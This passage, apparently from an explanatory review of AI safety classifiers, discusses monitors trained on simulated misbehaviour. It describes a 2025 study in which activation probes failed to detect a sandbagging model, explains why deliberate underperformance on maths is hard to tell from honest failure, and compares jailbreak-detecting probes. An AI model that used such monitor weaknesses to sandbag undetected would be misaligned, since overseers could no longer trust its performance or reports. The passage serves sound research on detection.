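Adding the third label can also lower accuracy on the original task. In the seventh row of the table, accuracy at telling acceptable from harmful text was 83.5% for an ordinary two-label classifier and 68.9% for the three-label one. Running a separate detector alongside the original classifier avoids this loss, and in the three cases the researchers tried, the detector recognized unfamiliar text about as well as the three-label classifier did.

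### Monitors trained on simulated behaviour

Some classifiers monitor a language model for its own bad behaviour, such as deception. Developers can rarely collect natural examples of this, so they usually tell a model to misbehave and train the monitor on the result. This training data is *off-policy*, meaning that it comes from a different model than the one the monitor will watch, or from the same model under different instructions. A model told to deceive may do it differently from one that deceives on its own.

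*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a failure of this approach to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, to imitate an even weaker one on school mathematics problems. They used the transcripts to train probes that read a model's activations, then tested the probes on models that sandbagged. The probes failed on one of these models, called Oak.

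The labels may be part of the problem, because a weak model's mistakes can look like deliberate underperformance to a stronger model even when the weak model is trying its best. Collecting transcripts from the monitored model would remove this mismatch, but if that model already sandbags, it would also do so in the examples that are supposed to be honest.

The probes in Anthropic's production system also learned mostly from generated conversations, and they worked well. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts were not in the training data, a probe alone almost matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. One likely reason for the difference is that dangerous instructions are visible in the text no matter who wrote it, so a generator can produce realistic examples. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem, however, looks the same whether the model failed or pretended to fail.
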